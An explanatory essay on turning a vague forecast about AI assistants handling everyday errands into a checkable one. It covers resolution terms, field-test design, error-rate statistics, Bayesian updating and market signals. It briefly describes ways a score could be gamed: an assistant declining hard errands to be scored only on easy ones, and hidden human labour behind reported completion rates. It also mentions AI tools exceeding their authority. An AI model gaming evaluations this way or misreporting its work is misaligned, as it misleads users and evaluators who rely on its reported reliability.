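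People who write forecasting questions know that vague terms make a forecast hard to judge. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling cultured meat for under $100. Near the deadline it was unclear what "regularly sell" or even "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the event had happened. A forecast that assistants will "reliably handle" errands in 2028 fails this test unless it defines the phrase, because even someone who saw every errand couldn't say whether the forecast had come true.

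### A version that could turn out false

This version is easier to check:

> By 31 December 2028, an AI assistant costing at most $30 a month will complete at least 95% of errands in a field test on ordinary people's own accounts, with fewer than one serious error per 1,000 errands.

It needs some small print.

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Users | 600 American adults, chosen at random from people who already shop and bank online |
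| Task mix | Errands from the users' own lists that a person could do online in under 30 minutes, including those on sites that block assistants |
| Permissions | Email, calendar, messages, saved logins, and payments of up to $200 |
| Confirmations | At most one yes-or-no question per errand |
| Success | The user accepts the result, and the business's records agree with it |
| Serious error | The user loses over $100 for good, misses medical care, or has private information sent to the wrong person |
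| Judge | A testing organisation with no financial ties to AI companies, with a panel to rule on serious errors |

Other people might reasonably choose different numbers, especially for more expensive errands such as booking flights. Someone who delegates five errands a week would experience a serious error about once every four years if the rate were one in 1,000 errands, and two or three times a year if it were one in 100.

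Changing a single term can change the answer completely:

- If the errands only involved looking things up on public websites, the success threshold might already be met. Browser Use reports 97% on Online-Mind2Web, though by its own judge.
- If the threshold were 50%, the best agent in *EverydayBench* (2026) would pass on that test's tasks. It completed 42 of 77 tasks on the live web, or 54.55%, which is a long way from 95%.
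- If the rules allowed no confirmations, every purchase by Muse or dots would fail, because both products require approval.
- If a tenth of errands involve sites that block assistants, even a perfect assistant can score only 90%. Leaving those errands out would raise its score to 100%.
- If the price limit were $3,000 a month, a company could pay somebody to check every errand.

Paying for checks is an example of what *Best practices for question writing* calls a trivial pathway, a way for a forecast to come true without the development it was about. Another is an assistant that declines difficult errands and is scored only on those it accepts. The test should therefore count a declined errand as a failure and disqualify an assistant that secretly uses human workers.

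A forecast that AI would "drive" a fifth of sales could be true or false depending on whether "drive" means influencing purchases or completing them. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* cites an estimate by Salesforce, a business software company, that AI influenced about 20% of global online holiday sales in 2025, or $262 billion. Agents completed only a small fraction of purchases themselves.

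Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* also includes a check on whether a headline overstates or understates the detailed criteria. "Assistants no longer need supervision" would overstate them here, because the rules let the assistant ask the user one question per errand. The testers should separately publish how often assistants finish errands unattended.

It is possible that nobody will pay for the test, so the forecast needs a fallback. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked 100 questions written by software and annulled three, all because the necessary data was unavailable, in one case owing to a US government shutdown. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions. A suitable fallback would be a developer's own completion figures, provided an outside auditor had compared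 them with businesses' records. If neither test results nor audited figures existed, the forecast would be void rather than false.

People should make the final decision. In the same study, agents running Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept search snippets at face value, and on their own would have annulled no questions. Such an agent might treat a press release as proof. In *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, Terraform and Goldhaber introduced a council of AI researchers for questions that need technical judgement. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, but here the testers would already have done the hard work, and the staff would only have to read two numbers.

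### A test on people's own errands

Each week, users would list errands they would otherwise do themselves and write down what would count as success before anyone started. *EverydayBench* also sets its criteria in advance, without requiring one particular answer. Software would then randomly assign about four in five errands to the AI assistant and the rest to a human assistant. The human would work remotely, with the same accounts, notes about the user and one-question limit as the AI.

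Comparing an AI assistant with a paid human helper matters because some errands are impossible. For example, nobody can move an appointment if the clinic has no free slots on any day that suits the user. An assistant that completes 93% of errands when the human completes 94% has missed the forecast's threshold, but it is nearly as good as the human.

*CoworkerBench* (2026) shows how much testers can learn by comparing each person's results with and without an assistant. In its core study, 21 people each did the same eight tasks in random order, four with an AI assistant and four without. Their scores were 21.0 points higher with the assistant, plus or minus about six. So few people were enough because differences in skill between them largely cancelled out. In a field test, comparing errands from the same user would similarly cancel out differences in how tidy people's calendars are.

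Grading should start after two weeks, so that both assistants have time to learn about the user and the user's clinic. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), people attempted 140 web tasks twice and took about half as long the second time. Their pass rate rose by 4.3 points on ordinary sites and by 8.6 points on sites that the researchers had altered to cause trouble.

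The testers also need repeated runs, but they can't keep moving a real appointment just to measure reliability. Weekly grocery orders already provide repeats. For other errands, extra copies of the assistant could do everything up to the last click, when software would block the request, as in ClawBench. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used five runs of each task and five rewordings, which would be enough here to report pass^5 alongside the ordinary success rate.

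Users would grade each result without knowing which assistant produced it. The testers would have to put both assistants' reports in the same plain format and delay the AI's, because a reply within two minutes would reveal that it came from the AI. Some users would still guess, so the testers should ask for those guesses and check whether they affected the grades.

Users may also be poor graders. *HANSEL* (2026), which tested a tool for checking web agents' work, gave 14 people the answers to eight tasks, half of them deliberately wrong. A field test could begin with similar practice results to identify users who need help with grading, such as someone who accepts "moved to Thursday" when the clinic's page shows Tuesday. An auditor should compare the real results with businesses' records a month later, since some mistakes take that long to appear.

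Using real accounts creates problems that invented inboxes don't. The testers would have to reimburse losses and let users stop at any time. The user's partner, whose messages both assistants would read, should also consent. A few weeks of ordinary email may contain hardly any serious attacks, so prompt injection needs separate tests.

### How many errands it takes

If the chance of a serious error is *p* on each errand, and errands are independent, the chance of *n* errands without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, that chance must be no more than 5%, so

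n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

To show with 95% confidence that an assistant makes serious errors on fewer than 1% of errands, a test needs about 300 errands with no serious errors. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which medical researchers use for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If a serious error occurs during the test, more errands are needed.

| Limit to be shown | Errands needed with no serious errors | With one | With two |
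|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

Testers can choose a different confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains. For 99% confidence, they would replace 0.05 with 0.01 and need about 460 errands without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%.

Finding no errors doesn't prove that an assistant is safe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked and for how long. For example, 300 errands with no reported errors are weak evidence of safety if nobody checked whether the assistant sent the insurance details to a stranger.

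A test of the minimum size would also often fail a good assistant. One with a true serious-error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would complete 300 errands without a serious error only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few errors. If each of the 600 users gave the assistant 20 errands, for a total of 12,000, it could make up to six serious errors and still show a rate below one in 1,000. An assistant with a true rate of one in 5,000 would pass this larger test about 99% of the time.

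Errands from the same user are not fully independent, though, because one confusing calendar can cause several mistakes. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of errands per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With 20 errands per user and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 1.95, so 12,000 errands are equivalent to only about 6,200 independent ones, and six errors would be too many. Recruiting more users would help more than asking the same users for more errands.

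Human assistants make serious errors too, so an AI assistant's error rate should be compared with theirs. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the study could have shown that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of patients who hadn't received it.

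Showing a rate below one in 10,000 is feasible for errands in general. If 600 users each ran five errands a week, they would produce 30,000 in ten weeks. But the rate for payments could be much higher than the average. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups, so the testers would need 30,000 payments to show the same for payments alone. If one errand in ten involves a payment, that would take the same users almost two years.

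Meta could observe 30,000 payments much faster. If a tenth of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users delegated one errand a day, it would reach that number in little over a day. Outsiders will therefore depend on the companies' records to measure very rare errors.

The limit on serious errors also counts a $101 loss the same as a $10,000 loss. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but some are catastrophic, so testers should publish the size of each loss as well as the number of losses.

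### How far each kind of evidence should move a forecast

Most people won't wait for a field test before forming a view. Bayes' rule gives a way to use weaker evidence in the meantime:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the forecast will come true ÷ chance of it if not).

Suppose a forecaster gives the 2028 forecast a 30% chance, or odds of 3 to 7. By mid-2027, a developer might publish an audited completion rate above 90% on users' own errands. The forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of this if assistants are on course to meet the forecast and a 10% chance if they aren't. Publication would multiply the odds by five, to 15 to 7, raising the forecast's probability to 68%. If no such figure appeared by then, the probability should fall to 19%.

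All the probabilities in the table are illustrative guesses, and each row starts again from 30%.

| Evidence during 2027 | Chance if the forecast will come true | Chance if it won't | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent field test finds over 90% success and few serious errors | 40% | 2% | 90% |
| A developer publishes an audited rate above 90% | 50% | 10% | 68% |
| A guarantee covers purchases the user didn't approve one by one | 60% | 20% | 56% |
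| Approvals per errand halve with no rise in complaints | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Consistency on newly written tasks rises sharply | 80% | 40% | 46% |
| A model sets a record on a familiar benchmark | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| Downloads double | 90% | 85% | 31% |
| A chief executive says the problem is solved | 95% | 95% | 30% |

A record score is weak evidence because somebody will almost certainly set one whether or not the forecast is right. Multiplying all these ratios together would double-count evidence, since much of it overlaps. For example, an improvement that reduces approvals would probably also raise the audited completion rate.

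The value of evidence also depends on how likely it is to appear. The Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about AI risk and turned their answers into 75 questions. It ranked questions by "value of information", which depends on how much an answer would change a forecaster's mind and how likely that answer is. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the institute's questions were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting sites. Only eight forecasters supplied the ratings, so the ratio is rough.

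In the example above, learning whether an audited rate had appeared would shift the forecast up or down by about 17 percentage points on average, compared with about four for learning whether a model had set a benchmark record.

### Signs that dependable assistants are close

A published unattended-completion rate would be the clearest sign, provided it included errands that the assistant declined or users abandoned.

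Fewer manual approvals are encouraging only if complaints don't rise. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says that users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats with its automatic reviewer, but it gives no matching figure for complaints. In an Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Experienced users may have learned that the agent was dependable, or tired of its questions.

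Approvals could also continue after assistants no longer need them. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), 52% of consumers want to choose how they pay when an agent is about to make a $300 purchase.

A refund guarantee is stronger evidence of reliability than a promise, because the company loses money when the assistant fails. American Express announced one in April 2026, when Fortune (2026) described purchases by agents as still relatively rare. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* (2026) are fairly narrow. The agent must be registered with the company and send it a record of what the customer authorised, and the customer must first try to return the item. The company may also reject claims about subjective requests, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A customer who authorised a particular electric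 toothbrush and got a different one could probably get a refund, but one who asked for "the best toothbrush" might not.

The page describes this protection as a future service. On 4 December, Apetrei (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that eligible Plus subscribers could start paying with American Express cards through Wallet, while still confirming each purchase. The guarantee would be much better evidence if it covered purchases that nobody had checked and if American Express published the number of claims.

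Businesses can already buy insurance for agents. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes an American policy that covers cases where an AI tool exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. Other policies depend on an audit. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get a policy backed by AIUC-1, a standard that includes more than 5,000 simulated attacks. The certification firm BSI offers a related certificate that combines attacks with a structured audit.

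The start-up behind AIUC-1 expects companies that pass its audit to get better insurance terms, much as drivers get a discount for airbags, a comparison that Fortune (2025) reported. But insurers also cover cars, which crash every day, so a policy shows only that an insurer has priced the risk. A falling premium for the same cover would be better evidence that agents were becoming safer. These policies also protect businesses, not individual users whose assistants make mistakes such as booking the wrong dentist.

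### Signs that they are not

Flat consistency scores would count against forecasts of reliable assistants, especially if success rates were still rising. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released over 24 months, the newest from mid-2026, and found only small gains in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on simulated customer service but barely present on a more open-ended test of general assistants. Agents often failed when repeating a task they had already completed, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, the newest models broke rules noticeably less often, and their stated confidence matched their results noticeably better. These models predate GPT-6 Astra, so repeating the tests with current models would be very informative.

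Insurers could also reduce their coverage of AI. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that more policies now exclude AI. It describes Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million to monitor companies' agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk itself. If even specialists like Harbor began to exclude payments or messages, that would suggest claims were worse than they had expected.

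Withdrawn permissions are harder to interpret. In November, PYMNTS reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents from shopping with card numbers that its customers had given them, while agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup. JPMorgan might be responding to fraud, or steering agents towards a channel it can control. Agents can still buy through Stripe with a one-time virtual card, although merchants say these cards cost them more to accept. If a bank blocks agents but later approves a connection for them, the block is only a delay. It would be more worrying if several banks gave agents access and then removed it after losses.

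Hidden human labour, like the contractors who made some of Muse's phone calls, would make a high completion rate misleading. A developer could address this by publishing the share of errands that involved a human worker. If that share stayed at 20% while the completion rate rose from 90% to 98%, the service would have improved, but users would still be relying on workers they couldn't see.
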